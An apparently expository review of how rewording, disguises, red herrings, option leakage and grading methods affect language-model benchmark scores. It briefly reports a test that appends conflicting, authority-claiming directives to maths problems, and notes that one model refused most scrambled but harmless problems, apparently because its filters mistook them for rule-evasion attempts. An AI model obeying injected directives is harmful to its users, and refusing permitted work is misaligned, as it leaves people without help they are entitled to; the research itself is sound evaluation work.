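The best-known result on layout is a 2023 finding by Sclar and colleagues, cited by Golsefid, that format changes which preserve the meaning could move accuracy on a single task by up to 76 percentage points. That was the largest swing they found in models of that time, not a typical one. Such a swing doesn't necessarily mean that a model lost the ability to answer, since a new layout can change how the model formats its reply. Cappelletti and colleagues changed Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score by 38 points just by supplying the start of its reply.

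Golsefid's own results show much smaller effects in stronger models. She took 100 school maths problems, edited each in several ways and at several strengths, and gave them to four models. The scores below are accuracies, with heavier edits given more weight.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
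| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

New layouts did not lower the scores of o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and paraphrases lowered them by less than three points. GPT-4o-mini's score fell 8 points with new layouts and 21 with irrelevant sentences. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four models, lost no points from either change, so general ability doesn't reliably predict which changes will lower a particular model's score.

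The last row reports a different kind of test, in which Golsefid appended directives that contradict the task, from mild suggestions to commands that claim authority. Every model performed worse. Because these directives tell the model to do something else, the drop is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

As with option order, the two strongest models' stable answers are weak evidence of how they would handle difficult questions, because school maths is easy for them.

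### Paraphrased benchmarks

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested paraphrasing on a much larger scale. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and gave them to 34 models. They kept the options in the same order, numbered 1 to 4, and took each model's answer from the first-token readout.

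They assembled 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly picking one of the six wordings of each question. For 28 of the 34 models, the MMLU score on the original wording was above the range of the middle half of scores on these versions. For five models it was within that range, and for one it was below. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

This shows that a drop is common, but the drop may be small. Each score averages over thousands of questions, so the 1,000 versions differ little, and a drop of well under a point could put a model in the first group. Lunardi and colleagues don't report the average drop, but they do report an average accuracy of 54% on single sets of paraphrases. The original scores in their table average 55% if every question counts equally and 59% if every benchmark does, which suggests a drop of between one and five points.

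The rankings of the models changed little. Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 if no pair swaps places, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at most about one pair in twenty swapped. But the 34 models range from random guessing to 87% accuracy, and most pairs are too far apart for a small drop to reverse their order. The result is less reassuring for someone choosing between two leading models a point apart.

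Individual answers changed much more than the scores. On average, a model changed its answer at least once across the six wordings on about 15% to 30% of the questions. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (−0.51).

Lunardi and colleagues find it hard to explain why the small models whose answers change least under rewording are so often wrong, but their table of scores suggests a simple reason. Four of the weakest models have the same score as one another on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. This would happen if all four always picked the same option number, such as "2", in which case rewording a question would never change their answers.

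Nobody checked these paraphrases by hand. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the paraphrases are sound because models give more distinct answers as more wordings are added, and because the first and fifth paraphrases have the same average accuracy. But paraphrases that changed a question's meaning would also produce more distinct answers, and they could be equally common among the first and fifth paraphrases, so average accuracy could still match. GPT-4o mini was also instructed to complete sentence fragments, which may have damaged some items from HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks. Each HellaSwag item is an unfinished passage that the options are meant to continue, so the correct option may no longer fit once the passage has an ending.

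### Right once, usually or every time

Faghih and colleagues removed the options altogether. They put questions from their four benchmarks to 13 models, none newer than 2025, and let the models answer freely. To describe the results, they defined several kinds of accuracy. Suppose there are $N$ items, item $i$ has $n_i$ wordings including the original, and the model answers $c_i$ of them correctly. Then

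$$A_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i = n_i], \qquad A_{\text{expected}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{n_i}, \qquad A_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge 1]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Strict accuracy counts the items that the model gets right in every wording, and any-wording accuracy those it gets right at least once. Expected accuracy is the chance of a correct answer when both the item and its wording are picked at random.

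Take three items with five wordings each, which a model answers correctly five, three and zero times:

| | Correct wordings | Strict | Expected | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 3/5 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1/3 | 8/15 | 2/3 |

An ordinary benchmark uses one wording per item, so it would report an accuracy of 2/3 if the original wording of item 2 is among the three the model answered correctly, and 1/3 if it isn't. None of these accuracies shows whether the model gave the same wrong answer to item 3 five times or five different wrong answers, so they don't replace the flip rate.

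Strict and any-wording accuracy also depend on the number of wordings. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each wording of an item correctly, independently of the others. It gets all of them right 59% of the time with five wordings and 39% with nine. Adding wordings can't raise strict accuracy or lower any-wording accuracy, so studies that use different numbers of paraphrases aren't comparable on either measure.

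Faghih and colleagues interpret any-wording accuracy as an estimate of what the model knows but can't always retrieve. This is plausible for their questions, because a model is unlikely to guess a date or a name correctly. It would fail for lettered choices, because a model that guessed afresh on each of five wordings would get a four-option item right at least once 76% of the time, and a yes/no item 97%.

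The table below gives some of their results. "Majority" is the accuracy of the most common result across the wordings. The last column is the share of items whose results differed between wordings.

| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Expected | Majority | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 21.0% |
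| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 94.2% | 88.9% | 92.4% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 39.2% |

When questions are reworded, gains and losses in accuracy largely cancel out. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B's majority accuracy is the same as its accuracy on the original wording, but its most common result differs from its original result on 23.1% of the items.

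On the two factual benchmarks, a response could be correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a mixed result. Qwen3-0.6B answered almost no SimpleQA questions correctly in any wording, but still had mixed results on 8.2% of the questions. So a high figure in the last column can mean that the wording affects whether a model attempts an answer. The figure also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, because both count as incorrect.

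For some models, any-wording accuracy exceeded the ordinary score by up to 30 points. Faghih and colleagues tried to recover some of this knowledge by having models paraphrase each question before answering. Six of seven models got more SimpleQA questions right, but the gains were small and mostly came with many more errors. Qwen3-8B went from 2.7% to 4.0% correct and from 48.3% to 76.3% incorrect, because it declined far fewer questions. The method worked best for GPT-4.1, which gained 2.4 points in correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

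Reasoning made the Qwen3 models more accurate and more consistent on average, and larger versions were also more consistent. But when Lunardi and colleagues prompted their models to reason and took a majority vote over five attempts, consistency fell by about 7%. Unlike the Qwen3 models, most of their models weren't trained to reason at length, and many of those produced faulty reasoning steps.

### Disguised problems

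A harsher test makes the question difficult to read. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised problems from a difficult American maths competition in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the word order, mixed two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. For nearly all of these, the prompt included the rule so that the model could reconstruct the problem before solving it.

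When the questions were disguised, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get around its rules. The open-weight reasoning models had the largest losses from actual failures rather than refusals. Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%, and some disguises reduced models' accuracy to zero.

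Most of these disguises have little to do with ordinary rewording. A model that fails on a letter-by-letter mixture may be unable to separate the letters, because it reads text in tokens that usually span several letters. All eight models did relatively well on the disguises closest to rewording, which replaced words with defined substitutes or inserted pairs of "not" that cancel out.

The gap between the open and closed models may also have causes other than robustness. The open models had between 7 and 120 billion parameters, and a response that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. Reconstructing a scrambled problem uses some of those tokens, so a model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it finishes.

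### A red herring

A short passage in plain English can hurt a strong model's performance more than scrambled text does. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and a second version of each with an added passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. A typical problem was 226 words long, and a typical added passage was 37. Each version was posed with and without a request for an explanation, and 38 models answered each of the resulting prompts five times.

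Adding the red herring passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by 27.3 points for one of them, and didn't measurably change for the other. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the loss from the red herring. The explanations also showed little sign of the problem, since the final answer followed from the written reasoning almost as often with the red herring (84.6% of responses) as without it (85.9%).

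The ability to reason seems to give some protection, although Akimitsu concludes that it gives none. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. But the two groups started from different levels, and the reasoning models lost 17% of their initially correct answers while the others lost 31%. Only five models without a reasoning mode were tested.

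Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini handled irrelevant sentences well in Golsefid's test, but her problems were much easier than Akimitsu's, and a remark that plainly has nothing to do with the sum is easy to ignore. In Akimitsu's problems, the solver first has to decide which economic situation applies, such as whether a constraint binds, and a plausible passage can lead it to choose the wrong one before it starts calculating.

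The added passages might mislead people too, since they usually assume that an exam question mentions something for a reason. Without human results on the same problems, it is hard to say how much of the loss is specific to language models. Akimitsu also keeps the problems private to keep them out of training data, so readers can't check whether every added passage is irrelevant.

### Could it be random variation?

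As with reordered options, some of the changes in answers after rewording may be random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much answers vary when the question stays the same. The researchers collected at least 30 responses per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, and split each model's error into bias, a consistent tendency towards a wrong answer, and variance, the scatter around the model's own average.

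Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model picks A in 18 of 30 responses and B in 12. Its average answer is (0.6, 0.4), while the correct answer is (1, 0). Using squared distances, which is one of the measures in the study, the split is

$$\text{bias}^2 = 0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32, \qquad \text{variance} = 0.6 \times 0.32 + 0.4 \times 0.72 = 0.48$$

The total error is 0.80, and 60% of it is variance. A model that picked B all 30 times would have a larger error, but none of it would be variance.

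Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error due to variance rises with the length of the reasoning. Even among a model's responses to a single question, the longer half had a clearly higher share than the shorter half, at similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were steadier than small ones on easy questions but not on the hardest. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the worked examples in the prompt also varied between responses, so part of the variance comes from the prompt. But the same pattern appeared in safety questions that the researchers simply asked 30 times.

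Anyone who tests a reasoning model with one response per wording will therefore see answer changes that the wording did not cause. The paraphrase studies mostly avoid this problem by always taking the most probable token, though that is less reliable for models accessed through a company's API. Akimitsu also set the sampling temperature to zero, and the final answer still changed about 0.6 to 0.7 times, on average, over five identical calls. The same variation could explain some of the mixed results that Faghih and colleagues report for GPT-4.1.

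Taking the most probable token can also exaggerate the effect of a rewording. If a model gives one answer a probability of 52% and another 48%, a paraphrase that moves three points from the first to the second reverses the answer. A user would see a different answer, but the probabilities would barely have changed. Sampling many answers to each wording would show the size of the shift.

Random variation can't explain a large drop in average accuracy, because chance changes go in both directions. When Akimitsu averaged the five responses to each version before comparing the versions, the red herring still lowered accuracy by 12.3 points.

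### Could it be how the answers are read?

Rewording a question may also change how a model phrases its reply, so that a rigid extraction rule misses a correct answer. Lunardi and colleagues' results are the most vulnerable to this error because the team read a single token and some of their models followed instructions poorly.

To avoid rigid matching on the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues had four models grade each response and accepted a verdict only if at least three agreed, including both of the stronger models. For maths, they treated equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Instability remained under both schemes, so rigid matching can't fully explain it.

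Akimitsu's data allow a more direct comparison. A model graded most of the responses, and on those the red herring lowered scores by 10.3 points. A fixed rule graded the rest, where the drop was 21.0 points. The two sets contain different responses, so the gap may come from the problems rather than the grading. But the drop was large even with the model, the more flexible grader, and a second flexible grader gave the same grades on 97.6% of a sample.

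### What memorised wording can explain

Many benchmark questions are public, and models have probably seen some of them in training. A model that had memorised a question word for word might answer the original correctly and fail on a paraphrase. Memorisation would fit the drop in most of the models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, and in all 13 models in the other study, where expected accuracy on GSM8K fell by between 3.3 and 6.4 points. But faulty paraphrases would also lower accuracy, because changing what a question asks often turns a correct answer into a wrong one and rarely does the reverse.

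Memory of the exact wording is probably not the main cause. If it were, models should fail on most paraphrases of the questions they had memorised. But GPT-4.1's majority accuracy on GSM8K is within half a point of its accuracy on the original wording, so it typically fails on only a few wordings of a problem. Faghih and colleagues also point out that models often fail on the original and succeed on a paraphrase. Qwen3-8B's expected accuracy on TruthfulQA was 2.5 points higher than its original score.

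Older benchmarks have had more time to leak into training data, so memorisation should affect them more. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the correlation (−0.33) wasn't significant. Memorised wording can't explain the effect of the red herring, since Akimitsu's problems had never been public.

Stable answers also don't rule out memorisation. A model may recognise a familiar problem in new words and recall the answer. In the test with disguised problems, it doesn't need to recognise the new wording, because the prompt has it restore the original text before solving the problem. The original competition problems and their answers are publicly available.

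## What the answer options and the question writer give away

Even when a question is new to a model, the way someone wrote it can help the model pick the correct answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gives an example from a Ukrainian exam for judges. It asks what a person under 14 may do independently, and the options are:

- A. exercise property rights in protected intellectual property
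- B. dispose of a bank deposit made in their own name
- C. perform minor everyday transactions
- D. perform various everyday transactions

The correct answer is C. The writer started from a fact in the Civil Code, turned it into a question and a correct option, and invented three wrong options. D replaces the code's word "minor" with "various", and A replaces the code's personal rights with property rights. Someone who knows the code could reject both without reading the question.

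Each step in writing an item can leave a clue:

| Step | What can leak | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a fact and write the question | A published question may be in the training data | Recall the answer |
| Write the distractors | Wrong options may be implausible or differ in style | Reject whatever sounds wrong |
| Place the correct option | Some letters may be correct more often | Always pick that letter |
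| For a yes/no question, choose a true or a false claim | One answer may be correct more often | Always give that answer |

### Answering with the question hidden

Experimenters can test how much the options reveal by deleting the question and asking the model to pick an option anyway. When Shah and colleagues did this in 2020 with a model trained on school science questions, its accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 55.3%. The model could still see the supporting passages, so it may have picked the option that matched them best. Shah and colleagues then retrained it to reject options when part of an item was missing or replaced. Its accuracy without the question dropped to 35.4%, while its normal accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, so a model can rely much less on this shortcut and still do almost as well on the full questions.

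In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four open language models a few examples and then only the answer options, without the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common letter. Llama 2 70B did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the correct answers.

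To check whether the models had memorised the questions, Balepur and colleagues showed them each question with either four copies of the correct option or four blank options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and none clearly did. The test would miss a model that remembered the text of the answer but not its letter.

The models also judged each option alone, as true or false. On ARC and MMLU they did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have been comparing the options. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, the even one stands out only when the others are visible.

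*Artifacts or Abduction* relied on prompting, but training can extract more. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports what happened when its researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, and then tested it on new items:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
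| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, with extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. The trained model scored slightly higher on it than on MMLU, even though more options should make guessing harder. This is probably because the machine-written distractors are easier to recognise. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce such problems, yet the trained model scored 93% on it, against 87% on the full benchmark.

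These figures measure how much information the options contain, which may be more than a model uses in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options.

### Filtering and shuffling a law exam

Ovcharov tried to remove the leak from the Ukrainian exam, which has 11,990 four-option items. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given each item's options eight times, in random orders and without the question, and picked the correct one 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 11.8% of the items, while guessing would do that on less than one item in the whole exam. Simple clues explain little of this, since always picking the option with the most words scores only 30.1%.

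Ovcharov then dropped the items that Haiku got right at least five times. Stronger models could still answer many of the remaining 8,128 without the question, even though Haiku's score of 20.4% without it made the exam look free of giveaways.

Some of their success could come from a preference for a letter that happens to be correct more often. If a model gives letter $j$ in a share $q_j$ of its answers, and that letter is correct on a share $g_j$ of the items, a model that ignores content would score

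$$\sum_j q_j\, g_j$$

The table compares this figure with the actual scores on the filtered exam:

| Model | Score without the question | Expected from letter preference alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B seems to do better than chance because it answers A on 92% of the items and A is correct slightly more often than the other letters. The first four models get information from the options. The other models Ovcharov tested scored at most about three points above what their letter preferences alone would produce.

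A second test is designed to remove the effect of letter preference on average accuracy. Ovcharov took 400 of the filtered items and moved the correct option to each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores content, its accuracy with the correct option at position $j$ is $q_j$, the rate at which it picks that position. These rates add up to one, so the average over the four positions is 25%, however strong the preference is.

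Sonnet 4.6 had a very strong positional preference, scoring 12.2% with the correct option at A and 65.0% with it at D. Its average was still 35.7%, well above the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6 had almost no positional preference and averaged 50.2%, while Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is within sampling error of chance. Shuffling the options therefore spreads the effect of a positional preference evenly, but a model can still pick out the correct option by its content.

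The exam and its answers have been public since 2024, so the stronger models may have seen them in training. Ovcharov tested for this by hiding a distractor, whose wording can't be worked out from the law, and asking the model to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, which suggests some exposure. But when the question was withheld, it was no more likely to pick the correct answer on those items than on others, so memory probably isn't the main explanation.

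Rewriting the distractors didn't produce a clean test either. Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions from the same area of law, so that every option stated real law. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy without seeing the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, which is below chance, so a model can still gain from avoiding the options that look best.

The leak disappeared only when the options had no meaning on their own. In *LEXAM*, a benchmark that Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built from Swiss law exams, the multiple-choice items list several numbered statements and ask which are correct, so an option might read "i and iii". When Ovcharov hid the statements, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on the four-option items. With the statements visible, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%, respectively.

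All the filtering results come from one exam and one filtering model. Filtering with several models from different companies might reduce the leak further, but it would also discard more items.

### Is it cheating?

Whether answering without the question is cheating depends on which clue the model uses. In HellaSwag, a model can tell a human-written ending from a machine-written one without understanding the passage. Rejecting "various everyday transactions" takes some knowledge of the law, but doesn't show that the model could apply the law to a case. A good lawyer who saw only the Ukrainian options would probably score above 25% too, though nobody has tested this.

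A model might also infer the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues had models write a question that fitted the options and then answer it, which worked about as well as answering from the options directly. They examined 43 ARC items where Llama 2 picked the correct answer this way and one of the options answered its invented question. In 42% of these items, the invented question had the same meaning as the original. This is a small sample of the model's successes, and inferring the question can't explain all of them.

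Ovcharov argues that models recognise the correct option in legal questions rather than reason their way to it. When he told Sonnet 4.6 to think step by step, its accuracy rose from 73.8% to 80.5% when it was shown the question and from 34.3% to 38.8% when it was not. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the two gains are too similar in size to show that reasoning helps only when the question is visible.

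Answering correctly with the question hidden also doesn't prove that a model takes the same shortcut when it can read the question. GPT-5.6 answered 95.8% of a sample of the filtered items correctly with the question present, and it may have solved most of them in the intended way. But an evaluator can no longer tell from a correct answer whether the model did so or used the shortcut. Ovcharov therefore recommends publishing the options-only score beside the normal one, as do Balepur and colleagues.

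### Choosing by elimination

A model that could rule out two of the four options on every item and guessed between the other two would score 50%, close to what GPT-5.6 scored without seeing the question. A model can also eliminate options when it sees the question, and so choose a correct answer that it wouldn't have accepted if shown that option by itself.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* tested this by asking about each option separately, using only items the model had answered correctly in every option order. On MMLU items, GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the correct options but rejected only 73.0% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the correct options and rejected 41.7% of the wrong ones. The models may be picking the least wrong option, but a bias towards answering "yes" would produce the same pattern.

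Two other tests used multiple-choice questions. When "None of the above" replaced the correct option, GPT-4o chose it 60.3% of the time and Llama 3 70B 22.6%. In the other test, meaningless symbols replaced the correct option and the prompt allowed the reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply on 59.5% of the MMLU items and chose an option on the rest, although it had consistently avoided the wrong options before the replacement. The models may have answered as if an exam question must have an answer among its options, as many students would. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results probably overstate the problem in current models.

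Elimination gets harder as the number of options grows. Fan and colleagues took 385 questions, each with five numbered statements, and offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations of the same statements as options.

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
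| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

The drop is only partly due to fewer lucky guesses. When scores are rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect score is 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro still falls from 0.58 to 0.34 and DeepSeek-V3 from 0.45 to 0.13.

The rest probably comes from partial knowledge. Five statements can be true or false in $2^5 = 32$ combinations, so a question with 32 options lists every combination, and the model has to judge all five statements correctly. With four options, it can often find the answer by judging only some of them. Suppose a model can judge two statements correctly and has to guess the other three. It can reject 24 of the 31 wrong combinations. If the three distractors are drawn at random from those 31, the model will pick the correct option about 70% of the time. With 32 options, eight combinations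 remain and its accuracy is 12.5%.

A score of 70% on the four-option version could therefore come from a model that knows two-fifths of the material on every question, or from one that knows everything on most questions and little on the others. The 32-option version distinguishes these two models, but it tests more than legal knowledge, because a model also has to match its five judgements to one line in a long list.

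### Where models put the correct answer

Developers increasingly have language models write test questions, and the models don't spread the correct answers evenly. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten models to write four-option questions and recorded where the correct option went. Llama-3.1-8B put it first 47.9% of the time, compared with 11.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both Gemini models put it in the middle positions more often. Almost every model put too few correct answers at D.

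A model that always answers A would score nearly 48% on a test written by Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B comes close to always answering A when it is given only the options, as in the Ukrainian exam, so it could do well on its own questions without knowing the answers.

When the letters were removed, nine of the ten models put the correct answer first more often, which worsened the imbalance. DeepSeek-R1's share of correct answers in first position rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. Asking for a balanced distribution helped, especially with larger and reasoning models.

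Tang and colleagues also found that, while a model was still writing a question, a small classifier could use the model's internal activations to predict the position of the correct answer better than chance. In Llama 3.2 3B, changing those activations moved up to 22% of the correct answers from A to B, compared with 8% to 10% for random changes of the same size. So the position seems to be partly determined before the model writes any options. Changing the activations sometimes changed the question as well, so it is a poor way to balance the positions of correct answers.

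A much simpler fix is to have a program shuffle the options afterwards. This removes the uneven placement completely but leaves any clues in the wording of the distractors.

### How many answers are "yes"

Writers of yes/no questions decide, deliberately or not, how often "yes" is correct. Two widely used benchmarks handle this differently. For BoolQ (2019), Clark and colleagues collected yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, and annotators answered them from Wikipedia passages. The share of "yes" answers, about 62%, depends on what people search for. For StrategyQA (2021), Geva and colleagues gave crowd workers a topic and the answer the question should have. The workers then wrote questions that need unstated steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. About 47% of those answers are "yes".

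Deciding the answer in advance gives a better balance, but someone then has to invent false claims. Like distractors in multiple-choice questions, false claims can reveal the answer by sounding implausible.

Another remedy is to write each question twice, once so that "yes" is correct and once so that "no" is. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding*, did this for questions about short videos. They also wrote three versions of each lettered question, with the correct answer at A, B and C in turn.

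When each question whose correct answer is "yes" is paired with one whose correct answer is "no", a model that always says "yes" scores 50%. If the evaluator gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right, random guessing scores 25% on average and always giving the same answer scores 0%.

Gao and colleagues instead report the share of pairs on which a model's responses differ. They presumably count responses as differing when one is right and the other wrong, since a model that gets both right has to say "yes" once and "no" once. On that reading, random guessing would give 50% and always saying "yes" would give 100%. The 16 models they tested ranged from 34.1% for GPT-4o-mini to 66.5% for Video-LLaMA-2-13B, which was less consistent than random guessing.

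Pairing questions makes them harder to word well. If the second version negates the first, it can be ambiguous in the way Hasan and colleagues found for questions with "not correct". If it asks about something else in the video, one version may be harder than the other, and a mixed result then no longer indicates a tendency to answer "yes".

### Taking the options away

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* proposes a more drastic remedy, in which the model answers without options and a second model, the matcher, compares the response with a reference answer. A small model can serve as the matcher because it doesn't have to solve the problem.

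The researchers first tested it on hard competition maths, where a program can check free answers reliably. They compared several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B with the program's verdicts, using Scott's $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The value is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

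| Grading method | Agreement with the program ($\pi$) |
|---|---|
| Lettered choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the free answer to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the free answer to a reference | 0.98 |

In 85% of the disagreements for lettered choice, the model got the item right with the options but couldn't solve it without them. Judging each option separately gave nearly the same overall accuracy as answer matching (about 50% against 52%), but the two methods often marked different items correct, so a plausible average isn't enough to validate a grading method. At an accuracy of 52%, a $\pi$ of 0.97 means the matcher and the program disagree on only about 1.5% of responses.

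Most subjects have no such program. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other when comparing models' responses with the reference answers. Models grading without a reference did worse, and for the strongest of them, over 80% of the errors came from accepting wrong answers. But the human graders relied on the same references as the matchers, so their agreement shows only that the matchers compare answers well, and both will reject a correct answer if the reference is wrong.

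Without the options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points across the models tested, with the best reaching about 60%. The ranking of models also changed, so the format can affect which model a developer picks.

Averaged over 17 models, answer matching cost no more than lettered choice, even though it uses a second model, and with some matchers it cost less. Models wrote longer responses when they had options, because they often solved the problem first and then, if their answer wasn't on the list, tried again or checked the options one by one. The matcher's short verdict added little to the cost.

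A model trained to score well might learn to give vague answers, or several answers at once, that the matcher wrongly accepts. The researchers didn't test for this. They suggest also publishing a lettered-choice score, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

Many existing questions can't be used this way because they depend on their options. "Which of these is a mammal?" has thousands of correct answers without its list. The researchers kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single answer, which removed more than half of the items and skewed the rest towards science and mathematics. The lettered question about the most likely cause of a patient's chest pain might also be unsuitable, since two doctors could defend different answers and a matcher with one reference answer would mark one of them wrong.

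## Questions whose labels come from the data

Mayne and colleagues built questions from six tables of records that already contain the correct answers. One table comes from a bank that telephoned thousands of people to sell them a savings product and recorded who bought it. An evaluator can ask a language model to predict who did, without having to invent wrong options or decide which answer is correct. The other five tables cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer that returns after treatment, employees who leave, and incomes in the 1994 US census. A seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars and has no correct answers.

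### From a table row to a question

Suppose a row in the income table describes a married man of 38 who works 40 hours a week in sales. Turning the row into a question takes five steps:

1. Choose the column to predict (here, whether he earned more than $50,000 a year) and leave it out of the description.
2. Sort the numbers into bins. An age of 38 becomes "25–54", and 40 hours a week becomes "full-time".
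3. Delete rows that now have the same description as another row.
4. Put the values into a sentence template. "Private" in the employer column, for example, becomes "employed in the private sector".
5. Add the question and the names of the classes, which are the same for every row.

Binning makes the description easier to read and similar cases easier to find, but it discards information. Everyone who works fewer than 40 hours counts as part-time, so a person who works 39 hours can get the same description as one who works 10. If only one of them earned more than $50,000, the third step keeps one answer and deletes the other, and a reader can't tell from the description whose answer was kept.

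The labels come from the table, but someone has to name the classes. For the bank campaign, the permitted answers are "SUBSCRIBED" and "NO SUBSCRIPTION". For employees and incomes, they are "YES" and "NO". Those two tasks are therefore yes/no questions with natural labels, and a model's bias toward the word "no" could affect them too.

### Fewer giveaways, but not none

Ovcharov found that the options in a law exam can reveal the answer even when the question is hidden. The class names in a label question can't do this because they are the same for every case. A model that never sees the case will, on average, score no higher than one that always chooses the most common class, and the evaluator can calculate that score in advance.

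The record itself can contain a clue to the answer, though. The bank's descriptions include the length of the last telephone call, which the bank learns only when the call is over. A call in which someone agrees to buy probably lasts longer than one in which they refuse. A model can reasonably use this information, but its score would then overstate how well it could choose whom to call.

The prompts for two of the datasets also state the base rates: 10% of the people the bank contacted subscribed, and 30% of the breast cancer patients had a recurrence. The table compares some of the models' accuracies with the score for always choosing the larger class at those rates.

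| | Bank campaign | Breast cancer recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Always the larger class | 90% | 70% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.4% | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.1% | 62.6% |
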